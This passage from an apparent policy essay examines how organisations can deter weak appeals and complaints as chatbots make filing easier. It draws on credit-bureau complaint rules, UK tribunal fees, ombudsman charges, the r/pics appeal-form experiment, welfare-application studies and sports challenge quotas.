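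The rule also depends on the bureaus' own records, which differ widely in how often they confirm an earlier dispute. About 90% of the people in the CFPB's 2025 analysis said they had already tried to resolve the problem with the bureau. Experian's records generally matched that figure by 2024, but Equifax confirmed only about 37% and TransUnion about 30%. Some people may mistakenly believe they disputed the entry, or may claim they did to get past the form. But if a bureau can have a complaint stopped when it finds no record of an earlier dispute, keeping poor records will reduce its workload.

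The industry's trade group also asked for limits on complaints from one phone number or internet address, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes*. Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center pointed out that people without broadband may complain from a library, where many users share an address. A limit could block them because of complaints from strangers, and could also block clients of a credit counsellor.

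The overhaul that the CFPB announced in June required people who create online accounts to verify an email address and a mobile phone number, but it didn't include a limit per internet address. The agency was also considering new categories that would let bureaus return complaints from people who hadn't disputed first or who appeared to be abusing the process. The agency didn't specify how it would identify abuse (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). If the bureaus make that judgement themselves, they will have another way to close a complaint without answering it.

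Complaints kept growing after the February warnings. American Default's *Legal Filings*, an unofficial tracker of the CFPB's public database, counts a record 662,917 complaints in May 2026. The database held about 5.6 million complaints for 2025, or roughly 467,000 a month. Growth might have been faster without the warnings. The May figure predates the June announcement, so it can't show whether the newer identity checks have had an effect.

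Meanwhile, the CFPB has fewer people to check what companies do with the complaints. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, a December 2026 report by Congress's auditors, found that the agency's staff had fallen by almost 40% between January 2025 and July 2026. The CFPB had started one enforcement case under its new priorities, compared with 8 to 56 a year in the past.

On 14 August 2026 the CFPB announced that it would stop publishing complaint narratives, which people wrote in their own words and could choose to make public. It argued that they were unverified, one-sided and unfair to companies' reputations. It still collects narratives and moved the older ones to another part of its website.

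*The Federal Agency That’s Supposed to Protect Consumers* (Jacobs, 2026) describes using the narratives to find problems worth investigating. Researchers could also test the industry's claims by searching the narratives for repeated wording. Copied text doesn't prove that a complaint is false, but without new narratives, outsiders have lost one of the few ways to check how much of the flood comes from templates.

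## Do fees and refundable deposits deter the right appeals?

The CFPB tried to slow complaints with warnings and waiting periods. An organisation can also charge for appeals, which gives people a reason to drop weak ones and pays for some of the reviewers' time. But the effect of a fee also depends on how much a person stands to win and how much money they have.

### The appellant's calculation

Suppose a decision costs a woman £500, and she values the effort of appealing at £20. Without a fee, she gains from appealing if her chance of winning is above 4%, because 4% of £500 is £20. With a flat fee of £200, an appeal costs her £220 and the cut-off rises to 44%. If the £200 is a refundable deposit, which she gets back if she wins, the cut-off is 31%. The formulas are

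cut-off with a flat fee = (effort + fee) / stake

cut-off with a deposit = (effort + fee) / (stake + fee)

| Stake | No fee | £200 flat fee | £200 deposit |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| £100 | 20% | Never worth it | 73% |
| £500 | 4% | 44% | 31% |
| £5,000 | 0.4% | 4.4% | 4.2% |

A fee therefore screens people by what they stand to gain as much as by the strength of their case. A woman with a 40% chance of recovering £500 won't pay the flat fee, but a man with a 5% chance of recovering £5,000 will, so reviewers see only the weaker case. With a refundable deposit instead, both would appeal.

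Deposits are much better than flat fees for people who are almost certain to win. With a £200 flat fee, nobody gains by appealing over less than £220, however obvious the mistake. With a deposit, someone sure of winning will appeal over anything worth more than her £20 of effort. For a £500 stake, an agency would need a deposit of £357 to get the same 44% cut-off as the flat fee, but people who won would get all of it back.

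All this assumes that she can find the money. If she has £30 until payday, she can't pay a £200 deposit, even with a 90% chance of winning and an expected gain of £410. She needs money for this month's rent, and a refund would come six months later.

An organisation that only wanted to offset the effect of chatbots could charge far less. If AI cuts the effort of appealing from £20 to £2, the cut-off for a £500 stake falls from 4% to 0.4%. A deposit of about £19 would bring it back to 4%.

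### Employment tribunal fees in Britain

The best evidence on fees comes from claims against employers rather than appeals against automated decisions. British workers could bring claims to an employment tribunal for free until 29 July 2013, when the government introduced fees for everyone at once. Simple claims, such as those for unpaid wages, cost £390 if they went to a hearing. More complex ones, such as those for unfair dismissal or discrimination, cost £1,200. Workers paid part of the fee when they filed the claim and the rest before the hearing.

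The Ministry of Justice's *Review of the introduction of fees in the Employment Tribunals* (2017) gives the number of claims by individuals and the outcomes of the complaints in them:

| Quarter | Claims by individuals | Successful | Unsuccessful | Settled or withdrawn |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Oct–Dec 2012 | 13,933 | 15.1% | 19.8% | 65.0% |
| Apr–Jun 2013 | 12,727 | 15.8% | 22.2% | 62.1% |
| Oct–Dec 2013 | 4,969 | 12.0% | 25.7% | 62.3% |
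| Oct–Dec 2014 | 4,335 | 13.0% | 30.2% | 56.8% |
| Jul–Sep 2015 | 4,281 | 12.7% | 29.8% | 57.5% |

Claims fell by almost two-thirds between the last quarters of 2012 and 2013. The ministry estimated that the improving economy would have reduced them by only about 8%. A new requirement to consider conciliation before filing a claim can't explain the initial fall either, because it began in 2014.

The government underestimated how much fees would reduce small claims. In its most pessimistic forecast, demand fell by 5% for every £100 of fees, which implies a drop of about 20% for a claim with £390 in fees. Complaints in that category fell by 69% in the first year.

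Claims rose again when the fees ended in July 2017. Claims for unpaid wages went from 549 that month to 2,926 in August and 2,027 in September, according to the law firm Irwin Mitchell's *New statistics reveal huge increase in employment claims since fees abolished* (2017). Employment Cases Update's *10,996 single ET Claims received in last quarter* reports that individuals filed 10,996 claims in a quarter about a year later, up from around 4,300 a quarter under the fees.

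The success rate fell, though it should have risen if the fees had mainly deterred people with weak cases. The share of unsuccessful claims was already growing before the fees, so the fees may not have made the mix of cases worse, but the figures show no sign that they improved it. The conciliation rule may later have led some people with strong cases to settle before reaching a tribunal, but the success rate had dropped before the rule took effect.

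One reason is that claimants often can't judge their chances, because they may not have a lawyer and their employer holds much of the evidence. The amount at stake also mattered. Between 2012/13 and 2015/16, the share of successful race discrimination claims that won less than £3,000 fell from 34% to 8%, and the median award rose from £4,831 to £13,760. These figures come from the judgment that ended the fees, the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017).

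The tribunal could order the employer to repay a winning worker's fee, but many employers didn't pay. According to research the court cited, even after enforcement action only 49% of successful claimants received their full award, 16% received part of it and 35% received nothing.

Suppose a worker is owed £500 in wages, and claiming them takes £390 in fees and £20 worth of effort. If employers always paid what they owed, including reimbursement of the fees, she would gain on average from claiming if her chance of winning was above 46%. If partial payments average half of what is due, winners receive about 57% overall, and she would need a chance above 81%. A deposit therefore works properly only if the organisation holding the money returns it.

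Appealing from these tribunals cost £1,600, and the number of appeals fell by 39% in the first year, less than the number of claims did. The fee may have deterred fewer people from appealing because those who had already pursued a claim had more at stake. But appeals also lag behind claims, and by the second year the fall had reached 53%.

### Why fee waivers didn't solve the problem

The government had planned to protect poorer workers by waiving all or part of the fee. It predicted that at least 24% of claimants would pay nothing and another 53% would get a reduction. In the last quarter of 2013, only 13% of the initial fee requests led to a waiver or reduction. That share reached 29% by early 2016, after the government simplified the application.

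The rules excluded many people who could not easily pay. A worker with £3,000 in savings generally had to pay the full fee whatever her income, and her partner's savings counted too. A redundancy payment could put her over the limit just as she lost her job. Applying was also difficult, and about three-quarters of applications failed in the last quarter of 2013.

The fees also raised less than expected. The government had hoped to recover about a third of the tribunals' costs, but after waivers it recovered about 13%. Claims by individuals fell by two-thirds, but the tribunals still needed judges, buildings and staff, and annual spending fell only from an estimated £75 million before the fees to £66 million in 2015/16.

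The trade union UNISON challenged the fees. Lower courts rejected its case, partly because nobody had shown that particular workers could not pay. In the Supreme Court, Lord Reed held that a real risk that the fees would prevent access to justice was enough, and that the fall in claims showed such a risk.

The government argued that families who didn't qualify for a waiver could save up. One of the court's examples was a couple with two children, where both parents worked full-time on the minimum wage. The government calculated that they would have to go without new clothes, social activities and other ordinary spending for about a month to pay the £390 in fees for a claim. Lord Reed held that a fee is not affordable if a household can pay it only by making sacrifices like these.

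He added that even an affordable fee can prevent access to justice if it makes it irrational to bring a claim. No sensible person would pay £390 to pursue £500 without being almost certain of winning and getting paid. He also faulted the government for ignoring the public benefits of enforcing employment rights. Shavell similarly counts the value of a reversal to people other than the appellant.

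The ruling did not forbid lower fees. In 2024 the Ministry of Justice proposed a flat £55 fee with waivers, which would have put the cut-off at 15% in the £500 example. Lord Reed's objection would have been weaker against a fee that small. But in October 2025 Justice Secretary David Lammy ruled out bringing fees back, according to HR Grapevine's *'A basic right'* (2025).

### Charging intermediaries instead

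An organisation can also charge only the firms that file appeals in bulk. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service (2025), which settles disputes between consumers and financial companies, introduced such a charge on 1 April 2025. Law firms and claims companies get ten free cases a year and pay £250 for each further case. If the consumer wins, the firm gets a £175 credit, so it pays £75. Consumers still pay nothing, and charities, relatives and friends who help them are also exempt.

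The financial company also pays less if the complaint fails, £475 instead of £650. The two sides together pay £725 whoever wins, so the ombudsman has no financial reason to favour either in these cases.

Suppose a claims firm keeps 25% of any compensation and spends £20 on each case. Before the charge, it could expect to profit from a £1,000 claim with more than an 8% chance of success. With the charge, the chance must be above 64%. For a £4,000 claim, the cut-off rises from 2% to 23%. The firm therefore has a strong reason to drop weak cases, but it will also drop some good small ones.

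Professional representatives probably brought weaker cases than people who complained for themselves. The Financial Ombudsman Service reports that in 2024/25 it found for the consumer in 27% of cases from professional representatives and 37% of those from unrepresented consumers. It also reports that representatives withdrew or abandoned more than a third of their cases, compared with 19% in the first nine months of the charge.

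Cases from claims firms fell from 29,300 in the last quarter of 2024 to 2,100 a year later, according to Legal Futures' *Lawyers making “fewer but better” complaints to FOS*. But at the same time, the financial regulator paused the handling of complaints about commission on car loans while it planned a compensation scheme, and the ombudsman's new cases of this kind fell from 14,400 to 400. Even if claims firms accounted for that entire drop of 14,000, their other cases still fell by 13,200.

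That is good evidence that the charge had an effect, though it may not account for all 13,200. The ombudsman also introduced an online form that requires firms to provide evidence at the start. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Charging professional representatives one year on* reports a higher success rate for represented cases and almost 27,000 fewer withdrawn or abandoned ones in 2025/26. The form may have contributed to both.

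It is less clear what happened to the customers. According to the Financial Ombudsman Service, representatives of all kinds, including friends and relatives, brought 45% of its 68,000 cases in the second quarter of 2025 and 10% of its 53,600 cases a year later. Represented cases therefore fell from about 30,600 to 5,400, while complaints from people without a representative rose from about 37,400 to 48,200.

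Some people seem to have complained for themselves when no firm would represent them, and those who won kept all their compensation. But the extra 10,800 complaints offset less than half of the fall of 25,200 in represented cases. Some of the people who didn't complain were probably waiting for the car-loan scheme, and others had weak cases. Some people with good cases may also have given up, but the published totals can't show how many.

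The charge also does little to limit the total number of complaints if individuals start to complain more. The ombudsman received 110,500 complaints between April and September 2026 (Professional Adviser, *FOS received 3,600 pension complaints between April and September*, 2026), only about 3% fewer than a year earlier. It expects 273,100 in 2027/28 (Professional Adviser, *FOS expects 273,100 complaints in 2027/28*, 2026), compared with 214,600 in 2025/26.

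### Two governments that didn't get their fees

American health officials proposed a refundable filing fee when Medicare received more appeals than its judges could handle. In November 2017 about 530,000 appeals were waiting, and appeals took an average of 1,217 days, according to the Office of Medicare Hearings and Appeals, which employs the judges. In 2015 only 3% of the 123 million refused claims led to an appeal, but that was still 3.7 million claims.

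The US health department, HHS, included the fee in its budget request for 2016. The fee would have applied to each claim at each level of appeal, according to the trade publication G2 Intelligence, so a hospital with hundreds of small disputed claims might have had to deposit a large sum. HHS expected $5 million from the fee in a $270 million budget for hearings, so it would have paid for very little extra reviewing.

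The Center for Medicare Advocacy, which represents patients, objected to a later version of the plan. AAPC, an organisation for medical coders, reported the Center's warning that the fee would deter doctors and suppliers from helping patients appeal. So patients can lose out even if only professionals pay the fee, just as they can when a claims firm drops small cases.

In 2018 the government proposed charging only for unsuccessful appeals and exempting patients, according to Bloomberg BNA (2018). An appellant who pays only after losing faces the same calculation as one who pays a refundable deposit, but doesn't have to find the money in advance. However, the government then has to collect from people who have just lost and may be unable to pay.

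The backlog shrank because a court ordered HHS to clear it and Congress paid for 170 teams led by judges. By 2022 only 19,802 of the backlogged cases remained at that level, according to the American Hospital Association (2022), which had brought the lawsuit. For genuine disputes between hospitals and the government, hiring judges was a workable alternative to deterring appeals.

In 2025, Australia's government tried to bring back application fees for freedom-of-information requests, which people can use to get evidence for an appeal. The fee would have been about A$50, with an exemption for people asking for their own personal information, according to Region Canberra (2025). These exempt requests made up 72% of the total in 2023–24.

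Under the exemption, the woman with the Robodebt letter could have requested her own file without paying. A volunteer looking for documents about income averaging would have had to pay, even though those documents could have helped thousands of people. One argument for the fee is that a hostile group would have had to pay A$50,000 to send 1,000 requests.

The government said that AI bots, foreign actors and criminal gangs were swamping the freedom of information system. But Rintoul reported in *Labor’s blame of ‘AI bots, foreign actors, criminal gangs’ for FOI attack* that key agencies could not produce proof of such cases. The bill passed the lower house in November 2025, but the government withdrew it from the Senate on 5 March 2026 after strong opposition (InDaily Queensland, *Labor scraps controversial freedom of information bill*, 2026).

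### Why some laws forbid charging benefit claimants

Some laws rule out fees for people on benefits. Germany's Social Courts Act makes proceedings free for benefit recipients, so charging them the fee that the states' justice ministers have suggested would require a change in federal law. Many American states also forbid appeal fees for people who claim unemployment benefits.

Even a small fee can be too much for people on benefits. The UNISON judgment cites *Ex parte Witham*, a 1997 case in which a man living on £58 a week wanted to sue but faced a court fee of at least £120. The court also heard about someone on benefits who could not afford £10 to challenge a debt judgment, and another who could not afford £20 to take part in a case about her eviction.

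A waiver could help claimants who cannot afford to pay, but they would have to learn about it and prove their income before the deadline. A ban on charges avoids that paperwork, but it also prevents the agency from using a charge to discourage weak appeals, even from the few claimants who could afford it.

### Paying Meta for access to a person

Social media platforms don't usually charge for an appeal, but Meta sells access to support staff. Its subscription, Meta Verified, includes 24-hour email or chat support, though Meta warns that it may not be available to every subscriber. According to its support page, Meta directs other users to help pages and an AI assistant for most issues. The subscription costs about $15 a month in the United States, according to the website TechIssuesToday. In 2026, Meta moved the subscription's features into a package called Meta One.

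For someone with a suspended account, the subscription can work like a fee. Social Media Today suggested subscribing for a single month to fix a problem and then cancelling. In the earlier example, the owner of the $40 account spends $2 worth of effort on an appeal, so she needs at least a 5% chance of success to make it worthwhile. If the $15 subscription were the only way to reach a person, she would need a 42.5% chance. The shop owner with a $2,000 account would still need less than 1%.

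Subscribers can reach support that other users don't get, but there is little evidence that this support makes a correct decision more likely. TechIssuesToday collected comments from users who said they had recovered accounts this way, but people who paid and failed may be less likely to post about it. In 6abc's *Paying Meta for 'Verified' Facebook customer service still can't restore stolen account*, a subscriber named Gomez said he had tried several times to recover a hacked account. In his latest chat, the agent first asked whether he was calling about bullying, and Gomez couldn't tell whether the agent was a person.

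The Digital Services Act lets users in the European Union complain for free, so there the subscription should buy only extra help. Elsewhere, subscribing may be the only practical way for some users to reach a person. Meta also has less incentive to improve its free support if frustrated users will pay for something better. Unlike a deposit, the $15 isn't refunded when the suspension turns out to be Meta's mistake.

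## Does making people put in effort filter out weak appeals?

A fee keeps out anyone who can't afford it. An organisation can ask for time instead, for example by making people fill in a form before a reviewer looks at their case. People who expect little from an appeal may not bother with the form, but someone with a good case and little money can still appeal.

### When effort sorts people

The theory comes from welfare economics. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, used "ordeal" for a burden on applicants that directly benefits no one. In their example, a payment is worth 100 units to one applicant and 10 to another. If qualifying for it takes effort worth 11 units, only the first will apply. Eyal and Herlitz give waiting, travel and form-filling as examples of ordeals in health care.

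The first applicant still loses 11 units, and unlike a fee, her effort doesn't pay for any reviewers. An ordeal is therefore worthwhile only if it keeps out enough weak cases or the work is useful in itself.

Nichols and Zeckhauser require the task to cost impostors substantially more than it costs the people it is meant to help. Shavell's sorting condition treats the cost as the same for everyone. For the $40 account, where an appeal was worth $36 to a wrongly suspended user and $4 to a rightly suspended one, $10 worth of effort was enough to separate them. But some people find a task harder than others do. Suppose they all value their time at $15 an hour. A fluent writer who broke the rules finishes the form in 12 minutes, which costs him $3, so he appeals. A wrongly suspended woman who reads English poorly needs three hours, which costs her $45, so she gives up and the reviewers see only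 the weak case.

Ideally, people with good cases would hardly mind the task. Nichols and Zeckhauser suggest paying medical bills only for patients in hospital, because most people who are very ill would rather be there anyway. But they mention a girl with encephalitis who preferred to be at home but had to stay in hospital to keep her coverage, until President Reagan had the rule waived. They concede that any workable restriction will let some impostors through and deny benefits to some people it is meant to help.

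### The r/pics experiment

The most direct test on appeals comes from Reddit, where volunteers moderate the communities. In r/pics, a picture-sharing community with over 29 million members, a user could appeal a permanent ban with one sentence. The moderators then had to look through the user's past posts and ask questions. One moderator had started asking for at least 200 words as a sign of good faith.

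In *AppealMod*, Atreja, Im and colleagues (2023) worked with the moderators to shift some of this effort to the users. From April to August 2022, 880 banned users appealed, and the researchers' software randomly assigned them to one of two processes. For 438 users, the moderators saw every appeal, as before. The other 442 received an automatic reply with a link to a form, and the moderators couldn't see a user's messages until that user had completed the form.

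Users had to copy the reason for the ban from their notice and explain the rule in their own words. They also had to describe what they had done and why, and say whether they would act differently in future. Finally, they had to pick which of five comments r/pics should allow. The median time to complete the form was 4 minutes and 50 seconds.

| | Ordinary process | Form first |
|---|---:|---:|
| Users who appealed | 438 | 442 |
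| Appeals the moderators could see | 438 | 131 |
| Appeals they answered | 263 | 105 |
| Appeals they granted | 48 | 42 |
| Abusive appeals they could see | 58 | 5 |

The form reduced the moderators' queue by 70%. It also hid most of the abuse from them, because only 9% of users whose first message was abusive completed it, compared with 33% of the others. The researchers identified abuse with software that sometimes misclassified users who were only quoting their earlier posts, but these errors should have affected both groups equally.

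Most of the people who gave up had not been abusive, however. The software classified the first messages of 259 of the 311 as acceptable. To see whether these people had weak cases, the researchers trained a model on 6,543 earlier appeals to predict from the first message whether moderators would grant an appeal. When the predicted chance was ten percentage points higher, the odds of completing the form were 40% higher. The form was therefore more likely to deter people whose appeals were likely to fail.

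Five minutes of work, worth $1.25 at $15 an hour, deterred a surprising number of people. Many users may have cared little about the ban, expected to lose, or disliked answering questions about their own behaviour.

### How many good appeals did the form lose?

Atreja and colleagues concluded that moderators granted roughly the same number of appeals in both groups, because the difference was not statistically significant. But the experiment was too small to rule out a large drop in successful appeals. Moderators granted 11.0% of appeals under the ordinary process and 9.5% with the form. The 95% confidence interval for the form's effect runs from a drop of about 5.5 percentage points to a rise of 2.5. A 5.5-point drop would mean that half of the users who would otherwise have won their appeals lost them because of the form. To reliably detect a drop of 1.5 points, the researchers would have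 needed nearly 7,000 users in each group.

Similar totals can also hide losses. Suppose 15 users who would have won under the ordinary process gave up when they saw the form, while nine others won only because their answers persuaded the moderators. The total would fall from 48 to 42, but 15 people would have missed out on an appeal they should have won. The answers could plausibly have persuaded moderators, who said that they provided context the moderators usually lacked. The moderators also replied to 80% of the appeals they could see from the form group, compared with 60% from the other group.

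The experiment also shows little about wrong decisions by software, because moderators had issued these bans and many of the successful appeals were second chances for people who had broken a rule. The moderators were more willing to lift a ban if the user apologised and showed that he knew the rules, and less willing if he refused to accept that he had done wrong. Some bans were mistakes, for instance because a moderator had missed a joke, but the results don't show how many.

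A classifier may mistake a woman's breast-cancer photograph for pornography. If the platform then asks how she will behave differently, she may give up, or confess to something she didn't do because she thinks it will help. It would be better to ask her what the classifier got wrong.

She can only answer that if she knows why the platform removed the photograph. In a pilot of the r/pics form, four of 88 users had received a ban notice that gave no reason. Even among the 34 who completed the form, 11 wrote that they didn't know why they had been banned. The researchers then let users whose notice gave no reason go straight to the moderators. Other organisations could copy this rule, since it is unfair to demand an explanation from someone who hasn't been told the reason for the decision.

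### Why two benefit programmes had opposite results

Larger studies of welfare benefits show that requiring effort can succeed or fail at filtering out weak claims. They cover first applications rather than appeals, but they can show who gave up, which the r/pics experiment mostly couldn't.

Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2013), in *Self-Targeting*, ran an experiment in 400 Indonesian villages with a programme that paid very poor families an average of about $130 a year for six years. In half the villages, officials visited households on a list and automatically enrolled those that passed a test based on their possessions, such as a motorbike, and the quality of their house. In the other half, people had to apply to take the same test, which meant travelling a few kilometres, queuing and losing about half a day's work.

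Requiring people to apply directed the money to poorer families. Recipients in villages that required applications consumed 21% less per person than recipients in the automatic villages. The poorest households were also twice as likely to be enrolled when they had to apply, partly because the officials' lists had missed many of them. Still, about 40% of the poorest didn't apply.

Making it harder to apply didn't improve the results. In some villages the researchers moved the application site further away or required both spouses to attend. Some of these changes reduced the number of applicants, but they put off rich and poor about equally. The researchers think richer families expected to fail the test, so even a small burden was enough to deter them.

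*Who Is Screened Out?* (Deshpande and Li, 2019) studied the closure of 118 Social Security offices in the United States. Staff at these offices help people apply for disability benefits but don't make the medical decision. The study compared areas that lost their nearest office with areas that would lose theirs several years later. After a closure, applications fell by 10%, but the number of people who received benefits fell by 16%. The people who stopped applying therefore had better cases, on average, than the people who continued.

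| What happened to such applicants | Fall in applications |
|---|---:|
| Refused for good | 5% |
| Refused at first, then approved on appeal | 34% |
| Approved at first, might recover | 17% |
| Approved at first, not expected to recover | 3% |

Applications fell most among the people an appeals system is supposed to help. They fell by 14% among people who hadn't finished high school, compared with 5% among college graduates. Overall, the closures put off about 34 people who would have received benefits for every ten who would have been refused.

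Whether the closures did more harm than good depends on who ought to receive benefits. Under the government's existing standards, Deshpande and Li estimated that the closures cost society 5.4 times as much as they saved. If only the most severely disabled people deserve benefits, the closures were a net gain, because hardly any of those people gave up.

The results differ partly because the Indonesian applicants could predict the decision better than the American ones. An Indonesian family with a motorbike and a solid house had good reason to expect a refusal. An American with a moderately severe condition had much less basis for a prediction, and even the trained examiners who first assessed such cases often reached a different decision from the judges who heard the appeals.

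The kind of effort mattered too. Indonesian applicants had to travel and wait, whereas Americans lost help with complicated paperwork. In their online appendix, Deshpande and Li show that Nichols and Zeckhauser's model gives the opposite result if applying takes mental effort instead of time, because people with less education then find the task harder. Deshpande and Li attribute 54% of the fall in applications to crowding at neighbouring offices, which caused longer waits and delays, and only 4% to longer drives.

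An appeal over a stranger's loan in a credit file is more like the Indonesian case, because the person appealing knows they never borrowed the money. An appeal over a benefit calculation is closer to the American case. A short form may work well for the credit file, but the benefits agency should first explain its calculation and offer help with the form. The Indonesian results also suggest that once a small task has put off the people who expect to lose, requiring more effort will mainly deter people at random.

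### When a chatbot fills in the form

The r/pics experiment ended three months before ChatGPT's release. Atreja and colleagues chose open questions partly because they thought regret would be harder to fake in writing than by ticking a box. A chatbot can now write a regretful paragraph in seconds, explain the rule and probably pick the right comments. No one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment in which users could use chatbots, so the best evidence comes from job applications.

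Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied written proposals for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal addressed the job, and click data to measure how long the applicant had spent on it. Before chatbots, applicants who spent longer wrote more tailored proposals and, once hired, were more likely to complete the job successfully. A proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved an applicant's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by about $26, when most bids were between $30 and $250.

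By the spring of 2024, the same improvement was worth $15 or less. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, those that took longer were less tailored on average, and a tailored proposal no longer predicted that the applicant would do the job well. Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which written proposals carry no information, and found that employers hired the most able fifth of applicants 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

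*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) covers the months around that AI tool's launch in April 2023. The correlation between a tailored letter and an employer's reply fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, since employers couldn't tell which were which. Employers relied more on applicants' reputation scores from past jobs, which are harder to fake but put newcomers at a disadvantage. Overall hiring and job completion didn't noticeably change, so the damage in those first months may have been smaller than the simulation suggests.

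Something similar has happened in science. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that complex writing used to be associated with better peer reviews, but in manuscripts written with AI help it is associated with worse ones.

Reviewers of appeals should therefore stop treating a long or polished letter as a sign of sincerity. The moderator's 200-word minimum now takes no effort to meet with a chatbot, and it gives the moderator more to read. People who write without a chatbot still have to put in the effort, so the rule may deter the wrong people. Reddit moderators also check a user's posting history, which is harder to fake, but someone with a new account has little history.

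Wording can also affect decisions made by software. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) tests language models that decide what remedy a complainant should get. Rewording a complaint often changed the sum of money awarded, and complaints in the style of college-educated writers did slightly better on average. Rewriting every complaint in a standard style reduced some of these gaps but reversed others, and it didn't make individual decisions stable.

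A long wait would still put people off, because a chatbot can't shorten it. But waiting hurts a woman whose benefit has stopped far more than a spammer with other accounts to use, so a long wait fails Nichols and Zeckhauser's condition.

### Tasks that still carry information

A task can still separate good cases from weak ones if it depends on something that only people with good cases are likely to have. The woman in the Robodebt example has payslips that show when she lost her job. Someone who worked through the whole year has no such payslips, even if a chatbot helps him write a good appeal. The payslips also help the reviewer decide, so the effort of finding them isn't wasted.

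Take the insurer that receives 800 good appeals and 450 weak ones. With made-up but plausible completion rates, the effect of each task might be:

| What the insurer asks for | Good appeals left | Weak appeals left | Good appeals lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A written statement, before chatbots | 680 | 180 | 120 |
| A written statement, with chatbots | 784 | 441 | 16 |
| A medical record that supports the claim | 640 | 45 | 160 |

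Chatbots make the written statement almost useless as a filter, but they also allow 104 more good appeals from people who used to find writing too hard. Requiring a medical record removes 90% of the weak appeals, but it loses more good ones than the written statement does, with or without chatbots. Some patients can't get their records in time.

The insurer could reduce that loss by letting patients name the clinic that holds the record, then requesting the record itself. Patients would still be providing something a reviewer can check, whereas a box for explaining why the record is missing would invite more chatbot-written text. An agency should also check its own files before asking for documents, since in some of the Michigan fraud cases the missing information was already in the agency's files.

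Documents can be false, and AI tools make convincing forgeries easier to make. So a payslip is most useful when the reviewer can compare it with the employer's or the tax office's records. This check takes extra time, but much less than working out whether a 40-page letter contains a real complaint.

Naming the disputed fact takes less effort. The man with a stranger's loan in his file could select the entry and state that he never opened the account. A credit repair firm can do this just as easily, so this requirement won't keep out many weak appeals, but it shows the reviewer what to check. The agency would have helped Martin, the Michigan claimant accused of fraud, if it had shown her the weekly wages it had on record next to the ones she had reported and asked her to explain any differences.

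## Can quotas, identity checks and penalties stop repeat abuse?

When the same people or firms keep filing weak appeals, an organisation can limit how many they file. A credit repair firm, for example, can dispute the same entry a thousand times almost as easily as once.

The simplest limit is a fixed quota, such as two appeals per person per year. An organisation can also count only the appeals that fail, so that anyone who wins can appeal again. Or it can set no number in advance and suspend people who repeatedly file unfounded appeals.

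Counting only failures matters most to people who face many decisions. Suppose a platform's software keeps deleting a breast-cancer charity's photographs, and the charity wins 90% of its appeals. With a fixed quota of two, it gets 1.8 photographs back on average. If only failures count, it can expect to file 20 appeals before its second failure, and to win 18 of them. A spammer who wins 10% of the time gains almost nothing from the change:

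| Chance of winning each appeal | Expected wins with a fixed quota of two | Expected wins if two failures are allowed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.6 | 8 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 18 |

The charity benefits only if the reviewers recognise a good case. If they defer to the software and reject half of the charity's appeals, the charity will win only two on average before it has to stop.

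A per-person quota doesn't limit how many people appeal. A million people could each file one weak appeal without exceeding it. Quotas would therefore do little to reduce the German social courts' caseload if the extra cases come from many claimants with one dispute each.

### When to use a limited appeal

Suppose a user has one appeal left and keeps it if she wins. Let p be her chance of winning, S the stake (what a win is worth to her) and K the value of keeping the appeal for later. If she doesn't appeal, she still has K. If she does, she has a chance p of ending up with both S and K, and otherwise she has neither. She should appeal when

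p × (S + K) > K

which is the same as

p / (1 − p) > K / S

The left side is her odds of winning. If a kept appeal is worth a quarter of the stake, she needs odds better than 1 to 4, which means a chance above 20%. With a fixed quota, she would use up the appeal even if she won, so she would need a chance above 25%.

The quota works like a refundable deposit, except that the user risks a future appeal instead of money, so someone with £30 until payday can still appeal. But a user who expects no more adverse decisions places no value on a spare appeal (K is zero), so the quota won't discourage her from appealing even a hopeless case.

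K also falls as the quota's reset date approaches. If everyone gets two new appeals on 1 January and unused ones expire, people may as well use any they have left in late December, even on a weak case. An organisation can avoid a December rush by restoring each used appeal 12 months after the person filed it.

### Tennis and baseball challenges

Sport offers a clear test of this rule because cameras can show within seconds whether a call was right. *On the Optimality of Line Call Challenges in Professional Tennis* (Abramitzky, Einav and colleagues, 2012) studied 2,008 challenges from men's tournaments between 2006 and 2008. In most of these tournaments, a player could challenge the umpire's calls until he had been wrong twice in a set.

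The researchers derived the same cut-off, measuring value by the chance of winning the match. They had no data on calls that players left unchallenged, so they inferred how selective players were from the success rate of their challenges, since a player who challenges only when he is fairly sure will succeed more often.

Overall, 38% of challenges succeeded. When one player led a game 40–0 and the point mattered little, 56.4% succeeded, compared with 33.3% at 40–40. The rate was 26.5% in tiebreaks, which decide a set and leave little reason to save a challenge. As the rule predicts, players made riskier challenges when the stakes were high or a kept challenge was worth less.

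Abramitzky and colleagues estimated that tennis players got 97% of the benefit they could have had from using their challenges perfectly. Players lost the rest by challenging too seldom, perhaps because a bad challenge is embarrassing. A high success rate can therefore mean that people are too cautious, so a rising overturn rate doesn't prove that a new quota is working.

The quota also had a drawback, because in 11% of cases a failed challenge left the player with no challenges for the rest of the set. If he could expect another 28 points in the set, he had a 45% chance of facing at least one more close call that he couldn't challenge.

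Major League Baseball introduced a similar system in 2026. Batters, pitchers and catchers can challenge the umpire's judgement of whether a pitch passed through the strike zone. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails, according to Baseball Savant's *ABS Dashboard*. The Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026) reports that players made 10,557 challenges in the regular season and won 54% of them. Catchers won 59% of theirs and batters 49%, perhaps because catchers see the pitch better or challenge more cautiously.

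Baseball teams also took more chances late in a game. Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* covers the season up to mid-June. Teams with both challenges left won 60.2% of their challenges in the first inning but only 36.3% in the ninth, usually the last. Teams with only one left in the ninth were more careful and won 45.7%. Teams made more than two challenges in a game about a third of the time, mostly because they kept the challenges they won.

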